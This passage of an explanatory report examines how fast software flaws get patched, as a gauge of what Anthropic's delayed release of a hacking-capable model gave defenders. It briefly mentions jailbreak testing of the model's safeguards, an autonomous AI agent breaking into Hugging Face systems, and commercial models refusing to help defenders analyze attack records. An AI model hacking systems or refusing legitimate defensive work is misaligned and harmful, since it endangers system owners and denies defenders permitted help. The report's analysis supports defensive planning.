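# Vulnerability remediation speed as a measure of what delaying an AI model's release buys

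## How a software flaw is found, fixed and closed, and where a release delay fits

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that an attacker can use to do something the owner did not allow, such as copying a database or taking over a machine. Almost every large program contains some. For decades, few people had the skill to find serious flaws and write exploits, the code that turns a flaw into a working attack, which gave everyone else some protection. In 2026, AI models began to remove that protection. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, judged one of them so capable of finding and exploiting flaws that it withheld the model from general release and gave it first to selected organizations that could repair important software.

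A release delay is the time for which a developer withholds a finished model. Its value to defenders depends on how much they can repair before it ends, so the speed of repair is one way to measure that value. Repairing a flaw takes two separate steps. A programmer corrects the source code once, and then the owner of every machine that runs the program has to install the correction, which can happen months later.

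### From discovery to installation

A flaw in Ghost, a free program for running blogs and newsletters, went through the whole sequence in the first half of 2026. Ghost's developer says more than 100,000 websites use it. A researcher at Anthropic used Claude to find the flaw, which let a stranger read a site's database without logging in. *ANT-2026-69D8H6RP · tryghost/ghost*, Anthropic's public record of the finding, shows that it was logged on 15 February 2026.

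The first stage is discovery. A flaw that attackers know of or use before a fix exists is called a zero-day, because the software's maker has had zero days to repair it. Anthropic uses the term more broadly, for any flaw the developers did not previously know about. The "thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities" it reported in April were flaws its own model had found, and attackers may never have known about most of them.

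A person then has to confirm the finding, because the AI model has so far produced only a candidate. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or hypothesis that a human has not yet checked. Someone reproduces the problem, judges how severe it is and looks for an existing fix. Anthropic has hired six outside security firms to do this for flaws in open-source software (software whose code anyone may read and reuse). On the dashboard where it tracks its reports, Anthropic (2026) calls human review the rate-limiting step. By the time three researchers had checked and filed a single flaw in earlier work on the Firefox browser, Anthropic recounts, Claude had found fifty more inputs that crashed it. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, eventually asked for the findings in bulk, without a separate check of each. For Ghost there was one flaw to check, and the researcher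 confirmed it by hand.

The finder then reports the flaw to the maintainer, the person or company responsible for the program. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and by May 2026 some had asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. If a maintainer does not answer within 30 days, Anthropic's practice has been to take the report to an outside coordinator. Ghost's maintainers answered on the day they received the report.

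The maintainer then writes the corrected code, called an upstream fix because the machines that run the software, and the other products that include it, are downstream and receive the correction later. Ghost released its fix on 16 February, one day after the report, well under the two-week average that Anthropic gave for serious flaws found by its strongest model.

Releasing a fix publicly is a separate stage from writing it, even when only minutes pass between the two, because release changes what attackers can learn. The flaw is then an N-day, meaning that it is public and has an upstream fix but is still open on some machines. N is the number of days that have passed. Anyone can compare the old code with the new and find the mistake. This used to take skill and time, but Project Zero, Google's team of flaw researchers, now assumes that it takes almost none. In *Policy and Disclosure*,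 Silvanovich (2026) treats a gap of zero between fix and exploit as "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior".

The last stage is remediation, which means closing the flaw on each machine separately, usually by installing the upstream fix. *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, guidance from the US government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), covers other methods. It tells federal agencies to take a product off the network if they cannot update it, and describes temporary measures that block an attack until a fix arrives. The time between a fix becoming public and its installation on a given machine is the patch gap. It varies from machine to machine for the same flaw, because some owners install the fix the same evening and others never do.

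Attackers compromised many Ghost sites at the slow end of that spread. The Chinese security company Qianxin began to see compromised sites in early May, about eleven weeks after the fix. It eventually identified more than 700, including those of Harvard, Oxford and the search company DuckDuckGo, according to SecurityWeek's *Ghost CMS Vulnerability Exploited to Hack Over 700 Websites*. Qianxin warned many of the owners, but the vast majority did not reply. One file from the attacks had a creation time of 16 February, the day of the fix, which is only a hint that the attackers started work at once, because they can set such timestamps to whatever they like. The attacks began before Anthropic's full technical account came out on 3 June. The figure of 700 covers only sites that somebody attacked and Qianxin noticed, so it doesn't measure how many were still open to the flaw.

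Researchers measuring remediation often start with flaws that have confirmed attacks behind them, and the standard list is CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog. CISA lists a flaw if it has an identifier in CVE, the public register of known flaws; if there is reliable evidence that someone has used it, or tried to, in a real attack; and if there is a clear remedy, such as a vendor update. Scanning and published demonstrations do not count as attacks. Once a flaw is listed, US federal civilian agencies must act by a deadline. The deadline was three days for a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint server that *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, reported in July.

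### Coordinated disclosure and its deadlines

The finder and the maintainer normally keep a flaw secret from the time it is reported until a fix is publicly released. Under this arrangement, called coordinated disclosure, the maintainer has a fixed period to write a fix, and the finder publishes the details when the period ends, even if no fix exists. Without a deadline, a maintainer could leave the flaw open indefinitely without users ever knowing.

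The finder of a flaw usually gives the developer up to 90 days to fix it before publishing the details. If a fix appears earlier, the finder usually waits about 45 more days so that users have time to install it. A fix on day 20 would therefore lead to full publication around day 65. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (22 May 2026) describes both periods as the industry's long-standing convention and as the company's own policy. Google and Anthropic both aim to disclose flaws already under attack within seven days.

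During November 2026 both organizations announced shorter periods.

| Policy | Deadline after the report | Wait after an upstream fix |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | 90 days | 30 days |
| Project Zero, from 13 November 2026 | 90 days | none |
| Project Zero, from 2 February 2027 | 60 days | none |
| Project Zero, from 3 January 2028 | 30 days | none |
| Anthropic, reports made before 2027 | 90 days | about 45 days |
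| Anthropic, reports made from 1 January 2027 | 30 days for high and critical severity, 45 days for the rest | 30 days |

Under the new Google rule, the disclosure date no longer depends on the fix. Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* gives the example of a flaw that the vendor fixes on day 47. The details are still published on day 90, as they would be if the vendor had not fixed it.

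The main argument for shortening disclosure deadlines is rediscovery. Keeping a flaw secret for 90 days was reasonable when a second person was unlikely to find it in that time, but Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that rediscovery is becoming more common as models improve. Google's gradual schedule reflects what vendors told Silvanovich. With an immediate cut, flaws would have become public while vendors were still speeding up their repair work, and some vendors might have given up on a deadline they had no hope of meeting.

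The two organizations disagree about whether to wait after a fix before publishing the details of a flaw. Silvanovich considers the wait worse than useless, because attackers can work out the flaw from the fix and the delay creates "a false sense of secrecy". Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a 30-day wait so that downstream users can install the fix before detailed attack instructions are public. The Ghost case supports Silvanovich's view, but it is only one case, and less skilled attackers may still need the published details.

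None of this changed the rules in spring 2026. Anthropic's reports from that period were subject to the 90-day deadline, which the company did not enforce very strictly. In November it acknowledged that some serious flaws were past the deadline and still unpublished, and it gave the software's maintainers another 30 days.

### The delay of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to offer to the public. It gave access to the members of Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing flaws in widely used software. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), listed twelve launch organizations: Anthropic itself, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software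 also received the model, bringing the total to about 50 partners. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

Anthropic gave two reasons for holding the model back. The first was that defenders needed a head start. Anthropic wrote that models could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting flaws, and that others would soon have the same ability, some of whom might not use it safely. The second was a lack of safeguards. Anthropic said that it eventually wanted to offer "Mythos-class" models, meaning those at or above the level of Mythos Preview, to everyone, but that it first had to build systems able to detect and block their most dangerous outputs. By the update of 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Anthropic said in that update that no company had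 strong enough safeguards, and "that is why we have yet to release Mythos-class models to the public."

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to the group, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Each had to meet security requirements before receiving access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) repeated that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, anyone else yet had the necessary safeguards.

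One week later, on 9 June, the company put Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model, on general release. This was 63 days after the April announcement. In the launch post, Anthropic said it had been improving its safeguards for months and that they were "now robust enough for a general release". It cited more than 1,000 hours of outside testing in which nobody had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole range of blocked behaviour, although the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, also told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, that the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails". In the month before launch, the company had moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the safeguards.

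The stated condition for ending the delay was the quality of the safeguards. Anthropic did not claim that defenders had finished repairing the flaws Mythos Preview had found, or that they had reached any particular point in doing so. Any protection gained from repairs during the 63 days was an intended benefit of the delay, but it did not determine how long the delay lasted.

The release of Fable 5 on 9 June ended the delay, but because of the safeguards it may not have ended the head start, meaning the time during which selected defenders have a capability that attackers lack. Fable 5 runs behind classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests. When they detect a request related to cybersecurity, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Also on 9 June, the Glasswing partners received Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the cyber safeguards lifted. If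 the classifiers work, the public release did not give attackers the capability that the partners had gained for defence. The head start ends when attackers defeat the safeguards or obtain an equally capable model elsewhere, which Anthropic expected to become possible within 6 to 12 months. General access to Fable 5 was brief at first, because the US government placed export controls on both models on 12 June and Anthropic suspended them for all users. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives 1 July as the date of Fable 5's return.

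The head start also began before the delay did. According to the 22 May version of its dashboard, Anthropic began scanning open-source software with an early snapshot of Mythos Preview in February (Anthropic, 2026), and many partners had been using the model for several weeks by the time of the announcement. Anthropic therefore had between 101 and 128 days before Fable 5 came out, depending on which day in February it started. The partners had less time than that, and the organizations that joined in June had a week at most.

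Those extra weeks matter for the disclosure deadlines. A maintainer who received a report on 28 February reached day 90 on 29 May, before the general release. One who received a report on 7 April had until 6 July, almost four weeks after the general release. The deadline covers only writing the fix. Machine owners cannot install the fix until it is published, and most have no deadline for doing so. In the Ghost case, the first five stages took about a day, but the sixth was still unfinished on hundreds of sites eleven weeks later, which is longer than a 63-day delay.

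## Three views of what a delay of weeks or months buys

The history of the Ghost flaw can support opposite conclusions about a nine-week delay. Owners who installed the fix promptly were safe well before the attacks began, but hundreds of others were not. Commentators on Claude Mythos Preview also disagree about what a delay achieves. Some think a short delay protects a great many people, because a few organizations maintain the software that everyone shares. Others doubt that it changes much. A third group thinks the length of a delay matters less than what defenders do during it.

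### The case for a short delay

Anthropic's case starts from the small number of organizations that write the software everyone else runs. When a browser maker fixes a flaw, the fix protects every copy that installs the update. The same is true of operating systems, cloud services and the open-source components inside other programs. In its April announcement, Anthropic described its Glasswing partners' systems as "a very large portion of the world's shared cyberattack surface", meaning the places where an attacker could try to get in. About 50 organizations with early access could therefore protect billions of people who never used the model.

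Repairs made during a delay last after it ends, and browsers are the clearest example. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox, which normally updates itself. *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier, criticizes Anthropic's announcement but agrees that attackers will never be able to use those flaws again, though this is true only for copies of Firefox that have the update. Anthropic did not expect the work of defending the world's systems to be finished before other developers caught up. It wrote that this work might take years, while AI capabilities were likely to advance substantially within months, so defenders needed to start at once.

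Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, made a more general version of this argument in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, before Mythos existed. She was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had proposed lasting controls to keep dangerous AI models away from terrorists and criminals. Toner objected that such controls become more invasive and less effective over time. The first model with a given hacking ability may need a world-class computing cluster, but the cost of matching it falls quickly, and a high-end gaming chip can often do the same work a couple of years later.

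Society therefore can't keep the capability scarce, but defenders do get a warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. Toner calls the period between a capability's first demonstration in a leading model and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already urged more attention to this kind of preparation, alongside restrictions on the AI systems themselves. In cybersecurity, Toner suggested, society could use the buffer to train the operators of critical infrastructure, build new defensive tools with the best available models, and plan how the economy would recover from a large attack.

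Toner gives two ways to lengthen an adaptation buffer: withholding the model and forecasting the capability earlier so that preparation starts sooner. The buffer is therefore usually longer than a release delay. For Mythos-class hacking ability, the buffer opened by April 2026 at the latest, and it closes when attackers can readily get an equally capable model without safeguards. Toner supports using these buffers but doesn't promise that they will be long enough. She warned that changing infrastructure operators' security practices could be extremely difficult.

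*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the case for a head start as a mathematical game. An AI lab moves first, choosing how many weeks the defender will have its new model to itself. The defender and an attacker then race over the same few flaws, each taking one action a week. The defender has to find a flaw, write, test and ship a fix, and then wait for machine owners to install it. The attacker can either find the flaw and write an exploit, or wait for the fix and work backwards from it. A better model makes each action more likely to succeed. Whenever the attacker uses a working exploit, the defender loses points in proportion to the share of machines still vulnerable.

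When both sides receive each new model on the same day, better models barely help the defender. From GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks in the game rises from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defender's score improves only from −13.79 to −13.22, where zero would mean no losses. The attacker needs fewer steps to reach a working exploit and so gets there earlier, but in the game no model makes owners install fixes any faster. If the defender has Mythos Preview while the attacker stays one generation behind, the score improves to −9.47 and the frequency of attacks falls to 0.26. Landolt and colleagues conclude that defenders benefit from having a better model than attackers, however capable both models are. In their calculations, the lab does best with a window of about 12 weeks if the two sides are racing over one flaw and 24 weeks if they are racing over two, both longer than the nine-week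 Mythos delay.

Those lengths are uncertain. The language model GPT-5.1, playing five expert personas, estimated how likely each action was to succeed, and Landolt and colleagues chose the penalty for delay themselves. They say the game identifies a good strategy, not a precise duration.

Their treatment of installation is also generous. They took an industry average of 63 days to close a flaw, which matches the length of the Mythos delay by coincidence, and assumed that installation rises in a straight line until every machine is patched on day 63. The average machine then waits about 32 days, half the industry average. They also assumed that attackers can't obtain a similar model elsewhere during the window. Sceptics dispute these assumptions.

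### The sceptical argument

The sceptical conclusion is that where owners take months to install fixes, a delay of weeks changes little. Plenty of people have raised slow patching as a problem for Glasswing, but nobody seems to have argued in print from slow patching all the way to that conclusion. The premises are familiar enough to put the argument together:

1. A machine stays open to a flaw until its owner installs the fix or blocks the attack in some other way, however early the maintainer published the fix.
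2. For much of the world's software, owners take months to install fixes, and some never do.
3. A delay of weeks therefore ends while most of those machines are still open.
4. Each published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, so they can attack the open machines without the withheld model.
5. When the delay ends, or a rival releases a similar model, attackers can also find the flaws that nobody has fixed yet.
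6. For software of this kind, then, a delay of weeks leaves most owners in about the same danger as no delay at all.

Some sources support the individual premises without drawing the conclusion. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) repeats a 2023 estimate from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and National Crime Agency that 10% of devices may still lack a fix four months after its release, and that criminals can usually get an exploit for the flaw in less than a week. The first figure can support either side, since it would also mean that 90% of devices had the fix by then.

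The blogger bulutmf describes security as a race between four clocks: AI capability improves over months, vendors prepare fixes over weeks or months, organizations install them over months, quarters or longer, and attackers' tools spread all the while. The blogger thinks Glasswing may slow that spread but doesn't stop it. Bradley Smith, a security executive at BeyondTrust, wrote in Manufacturing Business Technology's *The Industry Is Having Five Conversations About Glasswing* that companies outside the programme still had the same patching schedules, approval procedures and budgets as before the announcement. Both still see value in the delay. The blogger considers it a cautious and well-considered step, and Smith wants companies to hurry while it lasts.

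A slow average patching time doesn't by itself show that most machines are still open after a short delay. The average can be several months even if most owners install a fix in the first fortnight, because a minority may take years. In that case even a short delay would cover most machines. The share still open at any point depends on the remediation curve (the share of machines still open, plotted against time), which can't be worked out from the average alone.

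A supporter of delay can also accept that patching is slow and still argue that delay helps. Suppose an owner takes 200 days to install a fix. If attackers can exploit the flaw from the day the fix comes out, the machine is in danger for 200 days. If they can't exploit it until 63 days later, the machine is in danger for 137 days. The sceptic replies with the fourth premise, that withholding the model no longer holds attackers back once the fix is public. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether attackers need a Mythos-class model to exploit a flaw quickly once its fix is published, or can do so with the tools they already have.

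The nearest thing to a formal statement of the sceptical view comes from Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*. In this model selected defenders get an AI system early, and the head start counts only if they put protection in place before two other events: capable attackers obtaining a substitute, and the public release. If each group's waiting time is random with a constant chance of ending at any moment, the probability that the defenders succeed is

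P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, λ is the rate at which attackers obtain a substitute, and τ is the length of the window in years. The fraction is the defenders' chance of beating the attackers if the public release never came. The rest of the formula reduces that chance because the window closes. Commey gives an example of a long window that helps defenders little. With μ = 0.5 and λ = 4, defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months. In a one-year window, defenders deploy protection first about 11% of the time. Making the window last forever would raise their chance only slightly, to one in nine.

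The result is very sensitive to the rates. In Commey's main example, defenders take just under five months on average and attackers just over a year. With those rates, the same formula gives a 63-day window a 33% chance of success and a one-year window a 70% chance. Commey chose both sets of rates for illustration and says nobody has yet measured the real ones. In the main example, a long defender-first window followed by release scores better than immediate release or permanent control, so the paper is not an argument against delay.

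Commey also shows how withholding a model could leave defenders worse off. A state agency or a large criminal group may be able to steal the model, buy access through an intermediary or use a comparable foreign one, while a small hospital can do none of these. If attackers find substitutes faster than ordinary defenders do, restricting the model prolongs the attackers' advantage.

The R Street Institute, a free-market US think tank, believes this is already happening. It argues that staged access fails to stop attackers, who have capable models anyway, and shuts out every defender the developer has not chosen. It prefers wide access through the market. R Street reasons that a bank with the same AI system as an attacker has the advantage, because the bank can scan its own private source code and permanently fix the vulnerabilities it finds.

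R Street's main evidence is an experiment by Aisle, a company that sells help with fixing flaws. Aisle gave small, cheap models the code containing some of the flaws Anthropic had publicized, and the models found many of them. But recognizing a flaw in a passage someone has already picked out is easier than finding it in an entire program. And if organizations take months to install fixes, as the sceptics argue, their remedy of giving all of them a better tool for finding flaws won't protect them quickly either.

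Schneier's doubts are partly about Anthropic's motive. Mythos Preview was very expensive to run, and he thought Anthropic lacked the resources for a general release, so that withholding it "makes a virtue out of necessity". He added that hinting at dangerous capabilities is a good way to raise a company's valuation. He also noted that the UK's AI Security Institute had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already on general release, comparable to Mythos Preview. In another essay, he and Barath Raghavan called Mythos a real but incremental step.

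A delay caused by a shortage of chips gives defenders as many days as one chosen for safety. The motive could still affect when the delay ends, because a company waiting for chips would release its model when they arrived, whatever defenders had done by then. Schneier's point about GPT-5.5 is a stronger objection, because if attackers could already use a similar model, defenders' head start was much shorter than the delay.

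### Using the time well

Shaun Ee and Jam Kraprayoon (2026) think the argument over access leaves out most of the work. Their article *Beyond Glasswing*, published in *Lawfare* on 8 June, the day before Fable 5 came out, compares a release delay to a pandemic lockdown. A lockdown gives a country time to make and distribute vaccines, but it achieves little if the country doesn't do so. They cite as a warning China, which suppressed Covid-19 for about two years but used weaker vaccines and left many old people unvaccinated. A wave of deaths followed when the restrictions ended.

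Almost a year before Glasswing, *Asymmetry by Design* (Ee, Covino and colleagues, 2025) proposed "differential access", a strategy of shaping who can use AI hacking capabilities so that defenders gain more from them than attackers. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the think tank that published the report, recommends promoting the widest possible use of lower-risk capabilities. For medium-risk ones, it recommends controlled distribution that puts certain defenders first. The report also suggested small coalitions between AI developers and organizations such as Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, all three of which later joined Glasswing.

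By June 2026, Ee and Kraprayoon thought developers were following only half of the strategy, managing access to keep models from attackers but doing too little to promote access among the defenders who most needed help. Their essay sets out three tasks for a government-backed effort.

The first is triage, or deciding whom to help first. One approach is to start with companies that protect many others, such as cloud providers and firms that run security for their clients. Another is to start with energy, water, transport and communications, where an attack would do the most harm. Ee and Kraprayoon would also give priority to components that many sectors share, such as open-source packages and the devices at the edge of company networks. The four most commonly exploited flaws of 2024 were in these edge devices, according to the security firm Mandiant. Recovery time also matters. An electricity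 grid with good fail-safes might be back within hours, whereas a damaged water plant could take days.

The second task, translation, is to turn a powerful model into a tool that a water utility can run. A hospital can't let an AI agent act freely on systems that keep patients alive, so somebody has to adapt the tool to the hospital's routines and test it first. ARPA-H, a US health research agency, is spending more than $40 million on a programme to build tools that automatically find and patch flaws in hospital systems, along with a simulated hospital to test them on. Ee and Kraprayoon want similar programmes for ports, water and power. They also suggest that governments promise to buy tools that meet a set standard, which would give companies a reason to build them.

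The remaining task is distribution. Many of the organizations at greatest risk have few security staff and old systems, and would struggle to install a good tool even if it were free. Ee and Kraprayoon propose sending engineers to work alongside their staff, possibly through a national service programme.

They accept that delay has drawbacks. It keeps useful models off the market, makes a developer's claims harder to check, and divides organizations into those that have the technology and those that don't. Waiting also helps for only a limited time, because open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have tended to trail the best closed ones by about eight months.

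OpenAI reached a different conclusion about who should receive access. Its April 2026 action plan calls for "controlled acceleration" and, TechInformed reports, rejects both unrestricted release and access for only a small number of selected organizations. Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) reports OpenAI's reasoning that the best approach is to equip trusted defenders faster than attackers can adapt. OpenAI does this through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, in which it says controls tighten as risk rises. On 14 April the company said it was expanding the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. It then released GPT-5.5 generally, and two weeks later it offered a more permissive version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, in a limited preview to defenders of critical infrastructure.

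Anthropic has since moved in the same direction. On 6 October it opened an expanded verification programme with three tiers of access. Any qualifying security team can apply, and the Glasswing partners will move into one of the tiers.

Wider access partly answers the complaint about excluded defenders, but Ee and Kraprayoon think it isn't enough. They judge that neither company had a concrete strategy for turning access to a model into protection for the organizations that need it most. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, likewise call both programmes important but limited in scope, and want the federal government to lead their expansion. Charles Herring's *Digital Storm* describes the same gap from a practitioner's side. If Mythos finds a flaw in your browser on Monday and the maker ships a fix on Tuesday, whether you are protected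 on Wednesday depends on how quickly you install it.

Such claims would be testable under Commey's advice to tie a defender-first window to milestones, such as tested patches and protected systems, rather than to a number of days. Anthropic set no such milestones for the Mythos delay.

Ee and Kraprayoon's programme of funding research, writing procurement standards and training engineers would take far longer than nine weeks. They say that training skilled people could take years. A government that began on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview would have achieved little by 9 June. Their argument therefore supports either much longer buffers or, more realistically, preparation that starts before a dangerous model exists.

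### Time to build safeguards

A delay also gives the developer time to work on the model's safeguards, a benefit that neither remediation speed nor the number of machines secured can measure. In April, Anthropic planned to try new safeguards on a less dangerous Claude Opus model and improve them there before offering Mythos-class models to everyone. Even if nobody had installed a fix during the 63 days, the delay could have been worthwhile if it let Anthropic release a model that refuses to help attackers instead of one that helps them.

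Sceptics reply that attackers will use whichever capable model has no safeguards. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* argues that safeguards can work as a strategy only if every developer with a dangerous model adopts them, including Chinese developers of open models, and that this will take regulation and negotiation. The blogger who wrote about the four clocks adds that a somewhat weaker model without restrictions can be more dangerous in practice than a stronger one with heavy controls.

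That reply is strongest for well-resourced attackers. Commey points out that even safeguards an expert could remove may deter the many would-be attackers who have little skill or patience. Anthropic's safeguards are harder to remove because the model runs on computers the company controls, although users may still find ways around the safeguards.

Safeguards can also hinder defenders. Commey describes a July 2026 incident in which an autonomous AI agent broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The company's security team wanted to use AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. Commercial models refused because the records contained real attack commands, so the team ran an open model, GLM 5.2, on its own machines. This is a single case, and Hugging Face did not name the models that refused, but it suggests that some of the time spent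 on safeguards should go toward ensuring that legitimate defenders can still use the models.

The objection is right that a delay can produce safeguards as well as fixes, but the fixes last longer. Safeguards on one company's model hold back only attackers who can't get an equally good model that lacks safeguards, and there will be fewer of these attackers as rivals catch up. An installed fix keeps working after that. Remediation speed therefore measures the part of a delay's value that remains once similar models are available elsewhere.

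### The facts in dispute

Most of the disagreement turns on facts that researchers can at least estimate:

- How long do organizations take to install fixes, and how much of the work happens in the first few weeks?
- Given a particular remediation curve, how many machines does a delay of 63 days protect that would otherwise have been open when attackers got the model?
- Did maintainers write and publish fixes during the Mythos delay, or did most of the flaws wait in a queue?
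- Which systems do owners patch very late or never, and how much depends on them?
- How fast do attackers turn a published fix into a working attack, and do they need a Mythos-class model to do it?
- How soon can attackers get the same capability from another developer?
- Can defenders patch much faster when they have a strong reason to? Ee and Kraprayoon's case depends on it, and so does OpenAI's.

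## How long organizations take to install fixes

Organizations that scan their machines for flaws fix most of the urgent ones within a month, then slow sharply. *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026), a report by Qualys, which sells scanning software, covers flaws in the KEV catalog, CISA's list of flaws already used in attacks. In the year to October 2025, 35% of vulnerable machines were still unfixed four weeks after CISA listed the flaw, and 21% after three months. Published median repair times range from 9 days in the same report to 621 days in an older study. Much of that difference comes from what the researchers counted.

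Organizations fixed one flaw, Follina, in the typical pattern, quickly at first and then slowly. Follina was a mistake in a Microsoft support tool that let attackers run their own code on a computer through a doctored Word document. Qualys saw it at more than 6,000 organizations, which had an average of about 400 vulnerable machines each. A week after the flaw became public in 2022, 79% of those machines were still unpatched. That fell to 57% after two weeks and 42% after 23 days. The average organization still had about 65 unpatched machines after 91 days and 15 after a year. This pattern differs from the game-theory model of a head start described earlier, which assumed that installation rises in a straight line until every machine is patched.

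### The 2025 figures

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual study by the American telecommunications company, combines records from several scanning firms on more than 13,000 organizations. Verizon took every flaw the scanners had found that was in the KEV catalog by the end of 2025, including flaws CISA had listed years before, and checked whether each organization had patched it on all of its machines.

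Organizations had fully patched 26% of these flaws, down from 38% a year earlier. They had patched another 58% on only some machines and had not started on the remaining 16%. When an organization fully patched a flaw, the median time from detection to completion was 43 days, up from 32. The median organization had 16 different KEV flaws to deal with in 2025, up from 11 in 2024.

The 26% figure is the share of companies that patched every affected machine, not the share of machines patched. A company that patches 999 of its 1,000 affected machines still counts as only partly finished. If each machine had a 91% chance of getting the fix, independently of the others, a company with 14 affected machines would patch all of them only 27% of the time. In practice, the machines that miss a fix tend to cluster in the same neglected parts of a company, so real companies should finish more often than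 this. Even so, the share of companies that finish can easily be low when the share of machines patched is high.

Qualys supplied Verizon's machine data, 1.01 billion records over four years, each year running from November to October. Each record covers one instance, Qualys's term for one KEV flaw on one machine, so Follina on 400 machines makes 400 instances. Qualys calculated how long after CISA's listing each instance closed, if it did. An instance that the owner had patched before the listing counts as closed on day 0.

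| Share of instances still open | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days after CISA's listing | 61.5% | 70.7% | 60.0% | 68.1% |
| 28 days | 44.6% | 34.8% | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| 91 days | 32.4% | 19.4% | 14.6% | 20.6% |
| 182 days | 25.8% | 11.7% | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| 364 days | 18.0% | 7.3% | 5.1% | 9.0% |
| Total instances, in millions | 68.7 | 120.8 | 295.8 | 527.3 |

The first column is hard to compare with the rest because CISA had just launched the catalog and organizations were still getting used to it. Owners installed fixes faster in 2024 than in 2023 at every point on the curve, then slowed to roughly the 2023 level in 2025. The British estimate quoted earlier, that 10% of devices may still lack a fix after four months, looks somewhat optimistic, since the 2025 share at that point was closer to a fifth.

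Qualys blames the setback on volume, which explains part of it. The number of instances grew by 78% in one year. If owners had patched the same percentage by day 28 as in 2024, about 142 million instances would still have been open at that point in 2025, compared with 80 million the year before. The actual number was 184 million. Growth in volume therefore accounts for about 62 million of the increase, and slower patching for about 42 million.

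It's less clear what the extra volume consists of. Qualys attributes some of the growth to broader coverage, while Verizon says the number of organizations in the data hardly changed from year to year. If the same organizations began scanning more of their machines, some of the extra volume already existed but hadn't been counted.

Some of the deterioration also came before CISA's listing. Owners had patched 16.6% of instances ahead of the listing in 2024 but only 12.1% in 2025, which pushes up the whole 2025 curve from its first day. Qualys keeps a second count that starts when the scanner first finds the flaw on a machine. By that count the share still open after a week rose only from 58% to 60%, whereas it rose by eight percentage points when the count started at the listing. Once a scan had found the flaw, then, owners were only slightly slower to act in the first week than the year before.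 (Roughly 60% remained open a week after detection in all four years, which Verizon suggests may be close to a natural speed limit.)

### How much stays open for good

About 47 million instances, or 9%, were still open on day 364 of the 2025 curve. Qualys describes them as stuck and notes that the curve hardly moved in its last twelve weeks, from 9.7% on day 280 to 9.0% on day 364. If they are stuck, 9% would be a fair estimate of the never-patched share, meaning the instances that stay open with no foreseeable end.

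The estimate is probably too high. CISA had listed many of the 2025 flaws less than a year before the data ended, so Qualys could not have tracked them for 364 days. Qualys acknowledges this and thinks it makes the end of the curve look slightly better than it should, but its own counts suggest that it makes the end look worse. In the 2025 group, 47.3 million instances were open on day 364 and 47.1 million were open at the end of observation, so almost none closed in between. In the 2024 group, the number fell from 15.1 million to 10.7 million.

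The most likely explanation is that Qualys had more time to watch the older group. An instance from 2025 that was open when the data ended seems to count as open on day 364, even if CISA had listed the flaw only a few months earlier. Some of those instances will have closed since. The curve flattens at the end at least partly for the same reason, since repairs made after the data end can't lower it.

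The older groups are a better guide to how many instances stay open after a long wait. About 4% of the 2023 and 2024 instances were still open at the last count. For KEV flaws on scanned machines, a never-patched share between 4% and 9% fits the records better than a firm 9%. The day-28 figures are much more reliable, since only flaws listed in the final four weeks could distort them.

### Why the medians differ

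Among the instances that owners closed in 2025, the median time from detection to closure was 9 days, the same as in 2024. Verizon's median, which comes from overlapping data and also starts at detection, was 43 days. Estimates of how quickly defenders repair flaws therefore depend heavily on which median is used.

The medians differ mainly because Qualys measures how long it takes to fix one machine, while Verizon measures how long a company takes to fix all of its machines. Both leave out cases that were still open, which makes both medians shorter.

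An invented example shows how large that effect can be. A company's scanner finds the same flaw on ten machines on the same day. The company patches four of them in the first nine days. On day 20 the scanner loses contact with a fifth, an unpatched laptop. The company patches three more on days 30, 45 and 60, and the last two are still unpatched when the study ends on day 90.

An analyst who looks only at the seven repaired machines will report a median repair time of 9 days, but six of the ten machines were still unrepaired on day 9. Slower repairs are more likely to be unfinished when the study ends, so a sample of completed repairs contains too many quick ones.

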